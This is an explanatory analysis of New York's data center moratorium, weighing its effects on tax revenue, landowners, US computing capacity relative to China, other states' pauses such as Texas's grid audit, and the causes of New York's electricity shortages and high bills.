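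New York towns could not expect as much tax revenue from data centers as Virginia's localities collect. Much of the Virginia revenue comes from a tax on business equipment, including computers, which companies replace about every five years. New York exempts this equipment from property tax, so its towns mainly tax land and buildings. In Virginia, construction makes up an average of 20% of a project's cost. At that share, a $750 million project would give a New York town about $150 million of new construction to tax. Some permanently installed equipment might also be taxable.

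Even in Virginia, the revenue varies widely by county. JLARC calculated that $150 million of computer equipment would bring a county between $400,000 and $10.8 million over five years, depending mostly on its tax rate. Counties that cut their rates to attract data centers collected the least.

New York's local development agencies also negotiate tax breaks for companies. According to French (2026), in *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers*, Hochul wants to end those too. She said "there should not be any tax breaks" for such profitable companies.

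### What the exemptions cost

New York currently exempts large data centers from sales tax on much of what they buy, so critics can't count the full sales tax on a project's computers as revenue the state lost to the moratorium.

Virginia's data center tax exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) cites JLARC's finding that each dollar of exempted tax brought back about 48 cents in other state revenue. At that rate, the state's net cost for the year was about $830 million. This calculation leaves out local taxes, so counties such as Loudoun may have gained while the state lost. Virginia Business reported that Jason El Koubi, who heads the state's economic development agency, responded by pointing to the 74,000 jobs.

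Reinvent Albany counted $321 million in tax breaks and cheap power for data centers in Rockland County since 2013, or $1.078 million per job, though the companies have not yet claimed all of it. NYPA, which supplied the power, denied that the public subsidizes it and said the program serves relatively small data centers, not hyperscalers. The figure suggests that the cost per job can be high, but it is not an estimate for the projects the order has paused.

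Repealing the tax exemption could affect developers more than the moratorium does. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that losing such exemptions could raise project costs by upwards of 7%. A 7% increase would add $52.5 million to the cost of a $750 million project. If the project were otherwise worth $100 million to its developer, the extra tax would eliminate more than half of that value, while a one-year delay would eliminate about 9%.

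Bahar and Wright are less worried about losing hyperscale projects. They found that state incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in hyperscale counties, and that power, land and fiber determine where those data centers go. Incentives equal about 62% of investment for colocation data centers, which rent space to many customers, so they matter more there.

The effect of repeal also depends on what other states do. Around 38 to 40 states offer exemptions, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, but several are reconsidering. Washington's governor has proposed ending the state's last exemption. Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke its exemption, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026), though a House vote alone doesn't change the law. Virginia kept its exemption but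 began taxing data centers' electricity in July, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 50 MW data center running at full load all year would pay about $4.8 million in tax.

If New York repeals its exemption, the state gets both jobs and sales tax from a developer that builds there anyway, and neither from one that leaves. Each departure would then lose the state more revenue than it would have under the exemption. Repeal would therefore make the question of whether developers relocate more important to both sides of the argument.

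### Land sales

Citing The Wall Street Journal, Fox Business illustrated what landowners could lose with the example of 96 Pennsylvania households that had reportedly received more than $500 million for about 17,000 acres, an average of about $330,000 an acre. Those numbers can't all be right, because 17,000 acres at that price would cost $5.6 billion. Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale* gives the area as about 1,700 acres, as does *Data Center Campus* by QTS, the data center developer that bought the land.

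The payments averaged more than $5 million per household. Doyle Watts, an electrician and mechanic who sold 23 acres with his wife, told Go Lackawanna that the money let him retire early but that giving up his home was not easy.

Few New York landowners could expect a similar price. The Pennsylvania land is next to an Amazon data center site near a nuclear power plant, and a consulting firm brought the 96 owners together and took the plan through local zoning. New York's two largest disputed projects, Stream's and TeraWulf's, are on industrial sites, not land bought from dozens of families.

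A landowner whose sale falls through still has the land, so the loss is the difference between what a data center developer would have paid and what the land is worth for farming, housing or another business. If the developer buys a year later at the same price, the owner loses only a year's use of the money. But the pause could lower the price, because a developer who can't be sure of a permit has less reason to pay $330,000 an acre.

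## Whether the moratorium weakens the United States

New York's pause probably reduces the country's computing power very little, because the state has only about 3% of planned US data center capacity and developers could build much of it elsewhere. The loss would be far larger if the biggest data center states also stopped approving projects. Texas did so three weeks after New York, although pressure for restrictions there was already growing before Hochul signed the order.

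### How R Street gets from New York to China

The R Street Institute has published one of the fullest arguments that the moratorium harms the whole country. It reasons that every app, streaming service and AI model runs in a data center, so too few data centers would mean fewer services, worse ones or higher prices. It also says that spending on data centers is supporting the national economy like a private stimulus program. In R Street's view, New York is rejecting these benefits while its legislators consider more than 200 bills on AI, and technology companies may eventually have to sell New Yorkers degraded products or charge them extra. R Street also argues that the moratorium means the United States builds less, which benefits China.

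For the last step of its argument, R Street cites two Democratic senators. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania responded to the order by saying "China wins." He had said of earlier moratorium proposals that he refused to help give China the lead in AI. In 2024, a bipartisan group chaired by Chuck Schumer of New York published dozens of proposals for speeding up American AI. In January 2025, Schumer warned that if the country falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere." R Street argues that his state is now undermining his goals.

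Schumer was speaking about national policy, 18 months before the order. His warning supports the premise that the competition matters, but not the claim that a pause in one state could decide it.

Much of the political argument about China was originally aimed at a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data center construction nationwide. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that on the day of Hochul's order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who opposes a federal pause, said a "blanket moratorium" would hand AI to China. Unlike a nationwide pause, New York's moratorium leaves developers 49 other states in which to build.

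### What the growth figures cover

R Street quotes the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis as finding that AI-related investment contributed significantly to economic growth in 2025, and more than information technology did during the dot-com boom. The quotation is fair, but the St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) covers only the first nine months of 2025 and counts software and research and development as well as data centers.

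Economists disagree about how much AI investment has contributed to US economic growth. *AI Added 'Basically Zero' To US Economic Growth Last Year* reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025 to AI-related investment. It also quotes Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, who thought AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year.

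Imports probably explain much of the gap. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $1 million on servers made in Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP until someone installs and uses the servers. Constructing the building adds to GDP immediately, because the workers and most of the concrete are American.

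R Street also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion on AI projects through 2028. Later forecasts of hyperscaler spending total roughly $3 trillion for 2026 through 2028, but the companies will spend some of this money abroad.

We can't tell from either figure how New York's pause will affect national growth. If a developer builds in Ohio instead, the construction adds about as much to US GDP as it would have in New York.

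### Whether New Yorkers would pay more

New York has almost 6% of the country's population but less than 1% of its data center capacity, so much of what New Yorkers do online must already run in other states. Companies don't generally charge them extra for this. It costs a company about the same to handle a request from Buffalo as one from Erie, Pennsylvania, if the same servers handle both. If the moratorium did make computing scarcer, prices would tend to rise for customers everywhere.

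Some businesses need computers close by, such as financial firms that trade in fractions of a second. They might pay more for space in the New York City area. In the free-market critique *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) argues that moratoriums protect existing data centers from new competitors and make their capacity more valuable. The order limits this effect by exempting data centers under 50 MW. New York's existing data centers average 23 MW, so a developer could still build one of average size.

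### New York's share of national capacity

According to Cleanview figures that Commercial Observer published in July, New York has 0.8% of the combined operating data center capacity of New York, Virginia and Texas, and 7% of their combined planned capacity. Its shares of the US totals are even smaller. The table compares New York's figures with Cleanview's US totals for June and includes building counts from Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* and *Data centers in New York*.

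| | New York | United States | New York's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating capacity, mid-2026 | 205 MW | 31,255 MW | 0.7% |
| Planned capacity, mid-2026 | 9,797 MW | 331,732 MW | 3.0% |
| Operating buildings, November 2026 | 16 | 1,419 | 1.1% |
| Buildings under construction, November 2026 | 2 | 571 | 0.4% |
| Planned buildings, November 2026 | 30 | 2,602 | 1.2% |

SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus in Tennessee has 1,836 MW in operation, nine times as much as all of New York. Both New York buildings under construction are on TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in Niagara County.

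Planned capacity is the best measure of what the moratorium puts at risk, but much of it will never come online, in New York and elsewhere. NYISO's forecasters expected 41% to 66% of the large loads in the state's 2025 queue to be on the system by 2035. If the same shares of New York's planned data centers open at an even pace over the eight years from 2028 to 2035, the state would add roughly 0.5 to 0.8 GW a year.

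If the pause delays all of these projects by a year, the country will be short by 0.5 to 0.8 GW until they catch up. Goldman Sachs expects US data centers to draw 66 GW in 2027, so the shortfall would be around 1% of that, and a smaller share of later totals. This is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because it assumes that no developer moves to another state and that none would have spent the year waiting for a grid connection anyway.

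### The gap between the United States and China

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. The ratio would be 7.1 to 1 if the United States had 1% less, and 7.0 to 1 if it had 3% less, which is New York's whole share of planned capacity.

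In November 2026, Epoch AI also compared the two countries' data centers and estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

China's main difficulty is getting enough good chips, and a delayed permit in New York doesn't help with that. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and as that shortage eases, its chips' weaker performance will hold it back more.

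Federal decisions about chip exports could change the balance much more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total.

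New York's projects are still significant despite these comparisons. Colossus 2 has roughly 630 H100-equivalents per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's comparison and Cleanview's figure for its power capacity. At that ratio, Stream's 500 MW project in Genesee County would have about 315,000, almost four times as many as Horinger. Powered sites are also harder for the United States to find than chips are to buy, so a pause on permits worsens an existing shortage. A critic who thinks a few months could decide the competition with China might reasonably worry about losing even one such site. But the country loses Stream's computing power only if Stream doesn't build it in another state.

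### Why relocation protects the country

The warning that projects will leave New York conflicts with the warning that America will fall behind. R Street expects some companies and jobs to leave the state and also says the country will be more vulnerable in the AI race. The effect on the country depends on where those companies go, which R Street doesn't discuss.

| What happens to a New York project | Effect on New York | Effect on the United States |
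|---|---|---|
| The developer builds in another state on schedule | Loses the project | Loses only the advantages of the New York site |
| The developer builds in New York a year late | Gets it a year late | Gets it a year late |
| An American company builds it abroad | Loses the project | Loses jobs and taxes, but the company keeps the computing power |
| Nobody builds it | Loses the project | Loses the project |

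Other critics expect data centers to be built elsewhere. Depp writes that when a government prohibits a data center, the facility "simply goes elsewhere." Allison Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute, agrees in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will. She still opposes most such restrictions because they cause what economists call friction, meaning anything that slows, diverts or stops economic activity.

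Schrager's two points are compatible, because moving a project has a cost even if the developer still builds it. In the earlier example, a developer could build a project worth $100 million in New York or a version worth $85 million in another state. If the developer moves, New York loses the whole project, but the developer loses only $15 million. The national loss is probably closer to the developer's than to New York's, since another state gets the jobs and taxes.

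A move abroad would hurt the United States more, but it wouldn't necessarily help China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If one of them built a data center in Canada instead of New York, it would still control the computers. The United States would have less direct legal authority over the building, and American workers would lose the construction jobs.

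### Whether other states are copying New York

The data center industry is less worried about projects in New York than about other states following its example. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Long and Webb that the real worry "isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent." If a state that large can pause permits, he said, developers have to assume it could happen anywhere. Schrager also predicted that restrictions were "almost certainly" coming in other states.

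Legislators in other states were already proposing moratoriums before Hochul acted. In March, KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) counted at least 11 states with such proposals, including New York. By June 8 there were 14, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). Long and Webb counted 15 the day after Hochul's order, which was too soon for the order to have inspired the extra bill.

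The count has barely changed since. The American Subcontractors Association's *Data Centers* (2026) still listed 15 states in late summer, though its list includes states considering other significant restrictions. On October 27, Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* that at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium. This is weak evidence against the idea that other states are copying New York, because most state legislatures don't meet in the second half of the year. The sessions that begin in January 2027 will be a better test.

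The bills vary widely. The next table gives the terms of six that the Rockefeller Institute listed. As of June 8, none had moved past introduction.

| State | Data centers covered | When the pause would end |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1 MW or more | When all grid connection requests are fulfilled, or July 2028 |
| Pennsylvania | 25 MW or more | After three years |
| Georgia | All sizes | December 2028 |
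| Minnesota | 100 MW or more | After a regulator's report, and no earlier than July 2027 |
| Oklahoma | 100 MW or more | November 2029 |
| Vermont | 100 MW or more | 2030 |

Virginia's bill would affect the country far more than New York's order. According to Cleanview's figures, Virginia has more than half of US operating capacity and 11% of planned capacity, and a 1 MW threshold would cover almost all of it. Vermont's pause would last longer, but few developers want to build there.

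Moratorium bills reached the governor only in Maine and New York. Maine's would have paused data centers above 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, almost three months before Hochul's order. The Rockefeller Institute reports that Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if legislators had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

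Data Center Watch (2026) notes in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that Maine still ended tax incentives for data centers and set up a council to recommend statewide rules. A developer comparing states would consider both changes, so counting only moratoriums understates how much states have tightened their policies.

Hochul's change of mind suggests that she was responding to the same pressures as politicians elsewhere. In May she said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium," according to Campbell. She signed one two months later, as voters were turning against data centers. In an August Siena University poll, New York voters supported the pause by two to one. Voters in Pennsylvania, which had no statewide pause, held similar views. Depp cites a July poll in which 74% of them opposed an AI data center in their community.

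Local governments have moved faster than states. In August the National League of Cities counted at least 76 that had tried to pass moratoriums or bans, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That count was incomplete, and other counts are higher. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that governors and state legislators were hesitant to follow New York, but that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Developers may find many different local rules harder to deal with than one state policy, because they would have to lobby hundreds of governments.

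New York could still influence other states. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* suggests that governors might copy Hochul's method of issuing an executive order while negotiating over a broader bill. That would let them act without waiting for a legislature. Hochul also campaigned on the moratorium and won, which other governors will have noticed, but the moratorium may not have won her many votes. Campbell reports an October poll in which only 2% of likely voters called AI data centers their most important issue in the race.

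### Why Texas stopped approvals

Texas matters most because many developers see it as the alternative to New York. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection. No project could move forward until they finished the audit, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers would have to disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water supplies, and plans for limiting noise and other effects on neighbors.

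Abbott's directive disrupted a plan to connect large projects to the grid in groups. ERCOT was due to tell developers on August 7 whether they qualified for the first group, called Batch Zero, but postponed the process. Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, reports that up to 200 GW of projects might have qualified, and that officials considered 65 GW of that the most likely to be built by 2032.

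Sixty-five gigawatts over about six years is roughly 11 GW a year. Delaying all 65 GW by a year would leave the country short by about 16% of Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027, or 13 to 22 times the shortfall from New York. That loss would be large enough to take seriously, even though the United States would still have about six times as much AI computing power as China, by Epoch AI's estimates.

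The actual delay in Texas may be much shorter than a year. By mid-August, regulators planned to audit up to 300 projects, and ERCOT had already intended to audit several proposals before Abbott stepped in (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy experts doubted the audits would do much to curb growth. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, complained to Webb that the pause could last only a day. She wanted a moratorium until the legislature met again in January.

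Most of the evidence suggests that Texas acted for its own reasons:

- A state law from June 2025 had already imposed new obligations on customers using 75 MW or more. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes it as the foundation for the new oversight.
- Abbott had sent regulators an earlier directive on data centers on June 10, five weeks before Hochul's order.
- Developers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times the record peak demand on its grid. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers.
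- Only 17% of data centers had answered a mandatory state survey about their water use, according to Webb.
- Abbott was running for reelection, and a poll released the week before the directive put him just one percentage point ahead of Hinojosa.

New York may have affected the timing or form of Abbott's decision, though there is no direct evidence that he was following Hochul. In June he had asked regulators to cut households' transmission costs and report on how they were protecting communities. In August he stopped approvals altogether, and by then Hochul had shown that a governor could do this alone. But pressure had also come from two other senior Texas Republicans, who had urged regulators a few days earlier to reject $33 billion of new power lines.

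### What Texas does to the advice to build elsewhere

A developer who gave up on New York in July and applied for a grid connection in Texas would have run into the audit in August. Each state that stops approvals leaves developers fewer places to move, which makes their threat to leave New York less believable but a national shortage more likely. If many states copied New York, the critics would be wrong that investment was moving to other states, but closer to right that such pauses weaken the United States.

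Dan Diorio, head of state policy at the Data Center Coalition, had said that New York's moratorium would send investment elsewhere, but he told Webb that the Texas audit, if regulators did it correctly, could "showcase the good actors" and keep Texas the national leader. Hochul had said New York's pause would last up to a year, while it was unclear how long the Texas pause would last. Diorio may have expected the Texas audit to be quick, or he may not have wanted to offend the governor of a state where his members have much more at stake. Texas was also checking projects against requirements that partly existed already, while New York still had to write most of its rules.

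Smaller developers in Texas were more worried. Landon Lill, an energy lawyer at Baker Botts, told Webb that a client had asked whether it could drop out of Batch Zero and get back its fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for a 100 MW project. Lill said smaller developers couldn't afford to keep their financing in place during the audit. Arushi Sharma Frank, an investor, thought the larger projects had enough money to wait. This fits Depp's argument that pauses can end up protecting the biggest technology companies from competition.

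Developers can still build in most of the country. In early November, three months after Abbott's directive, Cleanview counted 119 data center buildings under construction in Texas and 109 in Virginia. Many of the Texas projects had probably secured their grid connections before the audit. Based on Cleanview's national total, about 340 more buildings were under construction outside those two states and New York.

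## Whether New York's energy policy is the real cause

New York's energy policy has made electricity scarcer, as critics of the moratorium say, and the state's data centers are too few to have caused its high bills. But expensive gas and aging power plants have also raised costs, and the statewide power shortage that NYISO expects from 2033 would result partly from demand from data centers that haven't been built yet. Even critics who blame the state accept that large users should pay for the grid upgrades they need.

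### The argument that New York did this to itself

City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, published *New York's Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake* the day after Hochul signed the order. The article argues that demand from data centers becomes a crisis only where a state has spent years holding back power plants and transmission lines. In its view, New York has done so, the state's "unwillingness to expand supply" is the real limit on the grid, and the moratorium diverts attention from that problem. The article adds that Texas, Georgia and Virginia attract data centers mainly because they are willing to build.

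The magazine has other complaints about the order. Companies plan computing capacity years ahead, so a one-year pause is a bet that demand won't change much in the meantime. AI is also spreading through the economy, so nobody can be sure the order will spare the computing that hospitals, universities and banks need, as Hochul promised. New York was also already losing taxpayers. About one in a hundred households earning more than $500,000 left in 2024, the highest rate of any income group.

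City Journal nevertheless calls the order "plainly preferable" to the Act. The Act would permanently raise the cost of building data centers, while the order is temporary and might give Hochul political cover to veto or renegotiate the Act. However, the order's pause has no fixed end date, unlike the Act's. City Journal doubts the comparison will reassure investors, since Hochul is negotiating with legislators who, it says, don't want the industry to grow at all.

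The article doesn't name any power plant, transmission line or law that caused the shortage. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Hochul’s Halt of Data Center Construction in New York Is Met* (2026), Ken Girardin, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, blamed the state's 2019 climate law for subsidizing renewable energy, keeping new power plants from opening and imposing "huge costs" on utilities. The Free Beacon article adds that former Governor Andrew Cuomo closed the Indian Point nuclear plant in 2021, and that the state delayed or blocked two pipelines that would have brought gas from Pennsylvania.

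Justin Wilcox of Upstate United accepted that some concerns about data centers are valid, but said many of them stem from a "self-inflicted power generation shortage." The Goldwater Institute's *New York Shouldn't Run from the Data Center Future* (2026) argues that governments retired reliable plants before replacements were ready, then slowed new ones with permitting delays and green-energy mandates. It says a data center may expose those weaknesses, "but it did not create them."

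On the blog Truth on the Market, Depp makes a similar argument about the whole country but acknowledges more causes. US electricity demand was nearly flat for about two decades, so utilities and regulators got used to building little. Plant closures, slow permitting, equipment shortages, inflation and poor market rules then limited supply just as AI's demand for electricity surged. He compares a data center to a heavy truck that reveals the weakness of a neglected bridge.

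### How a data center changes other people's bills

An electricity bill consists mainly of delivery charges, which pay for power lines and substations, and supply charges, which pay for power plants and their fuel. A large data center can affect both.

Suppose a utility's lines and substations cost $1 billion a year and it delivers 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so its average delivery charge is $100 per MWh. A household that uses 7.2 MWh a year pays $720 for delivery. A data center that draws about 114 MW around the clock would add 1 million MWh a year. If every customer pays the same average rate, the effect on the household depends on how much new equipment the data center needs.

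| Situation | Utility's yearly cost | Electricity delivered | Household's yearly delivery bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1,000 million | 10 million MWh | $720 |
| Data center opens; new equipment costs $50 million a year | $1,050 million | 11 million MWh | $687 |
| Data center opens; new equipment costs $150 million a year | $1,150 million | 11 million MWh | $753 |
| Utility buys the $150 million equipment; data center never opens | $1,150 million | 10 million MWh | $828 |

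The household gains if the data center pays more than it costs to serve. The break-even cost here is $100 million a year, which is what the data center would pay at the old rate. Utilities usually charge large customers less per MWh than households, so the real break-even cost would be lower.

Customers pay power plant owners to keep plants available for when demand peaks. Suppose existing customers need 10,000 MW of this capacity at $50,000 per MW a year, for a total of $500 million a year. If new data centers need another 500 MW and few spare plants are left, the price might rise to $80,000 per MW. The data centers would pay $40 million for their own share, but everyone else's cost would rise from $500 million to $800 million. Making data centers pay for their own lines and substations wouldn't prevent this increase.

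Fuel costs work in much the same way, because the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the wholesale price for every plant. If existing customers use 20,000 MW and a data center's demand means turning on an older plant that raises the price from $40 to $42 per MWh, those customers pay $40,000 more for that hour. Long-term contracts protect some customers from such increases.

High prices should also attract new power plants, which would bring prices down again. How long that takes depends partly on how quickly a state lets companies build. Customers might pay the extra $300 million in the capacity example for two or three years if New York approved plants quickly, but they could pay it for a decade if it didn't.

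### Why New York's bills were already high

Electricity costs in New York have risen by roughly 64% since 2019, faster than in neighboring states or the country as a whole, according to *New York electricity prices climb well above national average report finds* (2026). The state's data centers can explain very little of this increase, because their 205 MW is less than 1% of peak demand.

Higher natural gas prices explain much of the recent increase in wholesale electricity prices. NYISO (2026) reported that the average price of gas at a major Northeast delivery point rose from $2.10 per million British thermal units in 2024 to $4.64 in 2025. The average wholesale price of electricity rose from $41.81 to $74.40 per MWh, or 78%. According to RTO Insider's *NYISO Pins High Electricity Prices on Global Gas Market* (2026), NYISO linked the rise in gas prices to the war in Ukraine and to growing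 US exports of liquefied gas, neither of which New York's government controls.

State policy did make New York more exposed to gas prices. Gas plants produced just under half of the state's electricity in 2025, and solar and wind only 9%, according to Third Way's *What's Driving Up New York's Electricity Bills*. Clean sources had a smaller share than in 2020 because Indian Point closed in 2021 and the state added little wind and solar power. Girardin therefore has a good case on Indian Point, although the slow growth of renewables also contributed.

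NYISO's *Least-Cost Reliability* (2026) notes that less than half of what customers pay goes to power plants and fuel, and the rest goes to delivery charges, taxes and other costs unrelated to supply. A new power plant would do little to reduce those other costs. They would include some of Girardin's "huge costs" for utilities, but he gave no figure.

### Closed plants and slow replacements

The record of closures supports the critics. Since 2019, New York has lost 4.4 GW of capacity to plant closures and added 2.9 GW, a net loss of 1.5 GW, according to NYISO. Indian Point could produce about 2 GW, so the state would have gained capacity if the plant had stayed open.

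This has left little to spare. Oil & Energy's *New York Electric Grid Faces Narrow Reliability Margin Heading Into Summer* (2026) shows how NYISO calculated the margin for summer 2026:

- The state had 34,615 MW of supply.
- NYISO expected peak demand of 31,578 MW.
- It needed another 2,620 MW in reserve, in case a large plant or line failed.
- That left 417 MW.

The margin had been 2,227 MW several years earlier. If Stream's 500 MW data center in Genesee County had been running, it alone would have used up the 2026 margin.

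NYISO also agrees with the critics that clean-energy policies are one cause, saying they have sped up plant closures and in some cases discouraged investment in plants that can run on demand. NYISO generally prefers competitive markets to state mandates, so it isn't neutral about policy, but its rules bar it from having a financial interest in the plants.

One such policy is the "peaker rule," which DEC introduced in 2019. It required the owners of the state's oldest and dirtiest plants, which run mainly when demand peaks, to install cleaner equipment, stop running at certain times of year or shut down. NYISO reports that costs have risen noticeably since the affected plants closed. It has also had to keep open some New York City plants that their owners asked to retire.

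Critics mostly leave out the rule's purpose, which was to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. During a three-day heat wave in June 2025, old gas turbines produced about 2.5% of the electricity from New York City's power plants but 28% of the plants' nitrogen oxides. NYISO calculated that replacing the output of old turbines and steam plants with modern gas plants could cut those emissions by more than 85%. The state could therefore have had cleaner air and more reliable power if it had replaced the plants as it closed them.

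State policy is only one reason construction is slow. In a summary of NYISO's long-term reliability plan, the American Public Power Association lists supply chain problems and rising equipment costs alongside public policy. Federal actions delayed offshore wind projects that New York wanted, according to the Post-Journal's *ISO calls for new generation, transmission upgrades* (2026).

City Journal's claim about transmission is weaker than its claim about power plants. The Champlain Hudson Power Express, a line into New York City, began delivering electricity in May 2026. Another project, Propel NY, would allow at least 3,000 MW more to flow between Long Island and the rest of the state. NYISO reports that New Yorkers have added nearly 6,000 MW of rooftop and community solar since 2019, which it counts mainly as a reduction in demand. The panels help on summer afternoons, though they produce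 no power on winter evenings.

### The shortage NYISO expects from 2033

On November 18, 2026, NYISO projected a statewide power shortage for the first time, Walton reported in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (2026). The Post-Journal's *ISO projects statewide power shortfall for first time* (2026) gives figures for the state and for two regions with separate problems.

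| Area | First year of shortage | Shortage that year | Shortage in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | 2033 | 225 MW | 1,850 MW |
| New York City | 2032 | 400 MW | 1,850 MW |
| Lower Hudson Valley | 2032 | 130 MW | 1,950 MW |

These shortages overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. A July draft of the assessment estimated that 2,000 MW of new capacity in New York City would probably solve all three. Two years earlier, NYISO had expected shortages only in the city, of 17 MW in 2033 and 97 MW in 2034.

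The draft *2026 RNA* (Popa and Burrell, 2026) explains that the state's plants must be able to meet demand on all but 0.1 days a year on average, or one day in ten years. Its model gives 0.115 days in 2033 and 0.596 in 2036, which is about six days in ten years. Those results already include emergency measures such as importing power and asking customers to use less. They are averages and don't mean that NYISO expects blackouts on particular dates.

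The statewide shortage is measured in "perfect" capacity, meaning plants that never break down. Because real plants do break down, the state would need more than 1,850 MW of them to meet the standard again.

*When data centers use power could shape New York's grid shortfall* (2026) lists the main assumptions behind the final result. NYISO expects new large customers to need about 2,700 MW by 2036, with 1,700 MW for data centers and 1,000 MW for manufacturers. It also assumes that about 2,600 MW of existing plants will be unavailable by then because of their age. The July draft adds that NYPA plans to close 517 MW of small gas plants and that neighboring grids will have 1,000 MW less to spare in an emergency.

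Without the 1,700 MW of data centers in the forecast, the 2036 shortage would shrink from 1,850 MW to roughly 150 MW. If the 2,600 MW of old plants kept running, there would be no shortage. This arithmetic is rough because not every megawatt counts equally in the model, but it shows why both sides can use the same forecast.

The critics' claim that data centers merely reveal the problem is therefore hard to defend for the 2030s. It is also hard to argue that New York could solve the problem just by keeping data centers out, because manufacturers, electric heating and electric cars will still add demand while old power plants wear out.

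The forecast also doesn't show how much of the problem is due to state policy. The 517 MW of planned closures clearly result from state policy, and the state could reverse that decision. The 2,600 MW comes from old plants, which NYISO discounts once they pass the age by which 95% of similar capacity had already retired. Their age isn't a result of state policy, although New York's policies may have discouraged companies from replacing them.

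The shortage could be worse than the assessment estimates. The assessment assumes that developers will complete about 6,200 MW of proposed solar, wind and storage projects, and it includes less than a quarter of the 12 GW of large loads that were waiting for grid connections in May.

### What happened in other states

Virginia, one of the states City Journal admires, has the same trouble, which suggests that New York's policies aren't the whole explanation. Commercial Observer cites JLARC, which estimated that Virginia's electricity demand would double within ten years if nothing limited it, mainly because of data centers. Demand had been almost flat from 2006 to 2020. JLARC thought it would be "very difficult" to build enough infrastructure to meet even half of the new demand, and it expected the growth to raise costs for all customers, not just data centers.

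JLARC's finding is a projection, but it deserves weight because JLARC is a government auditor that also reported the industry's large benefits to Virginia's economy. In Georgia, regulators are investigating whether data centers are shifting fuel costs to other customers. Texas, the third state on City Journal's list, stopped approving data center connections in August. All three states were willing to build and attracted far more data centers than New York did, but they still have disputes over who should pay.

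The best evidence on actual prices comes from PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, Pennsylvania, Washington, D.C., and all or part of 11 other states. Its recent capacity auctions have added billions of dollars to customers' costs. Depp cites a 2026 analysis by the consulting firm E3, which estimated that growth in peak demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the price increase between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years. Plant closures, other limits on supply and rule changes caused the rest. PJM lost more than 9 GW of generating capacity from 2023 to 2025.

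E3's report found that data centers caused about half of the increase. Depp rightly presents this as evidence against blaming them for all of it, but it is also evidence that they raised other people's bills substantially. The finding is more convincing because the Data Center Coalition paid for the report. The split is less exact than it sounds, though, because in a tight market, growing demand and plant closures together raise prices much more than either would alone.

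New York holds its own capacity auctions, so PJM's prices don't apply there directly. The example still shows what could happen if large data centers opened while the state had little spare generating capacity.

Juan Arias of CoStar, a property data company, made a claim about national electricity prices that goes further than the evidence supports. He told the real-estate publication Commercial Observer that US prices were flat at 14 or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for more than a decade, then rose to nearly 20 cents in the last four or five years, "in line with data center construction." He put the growth at 7% a year above inflation and attributed much of it to the cost of new generating capacity for data centers.

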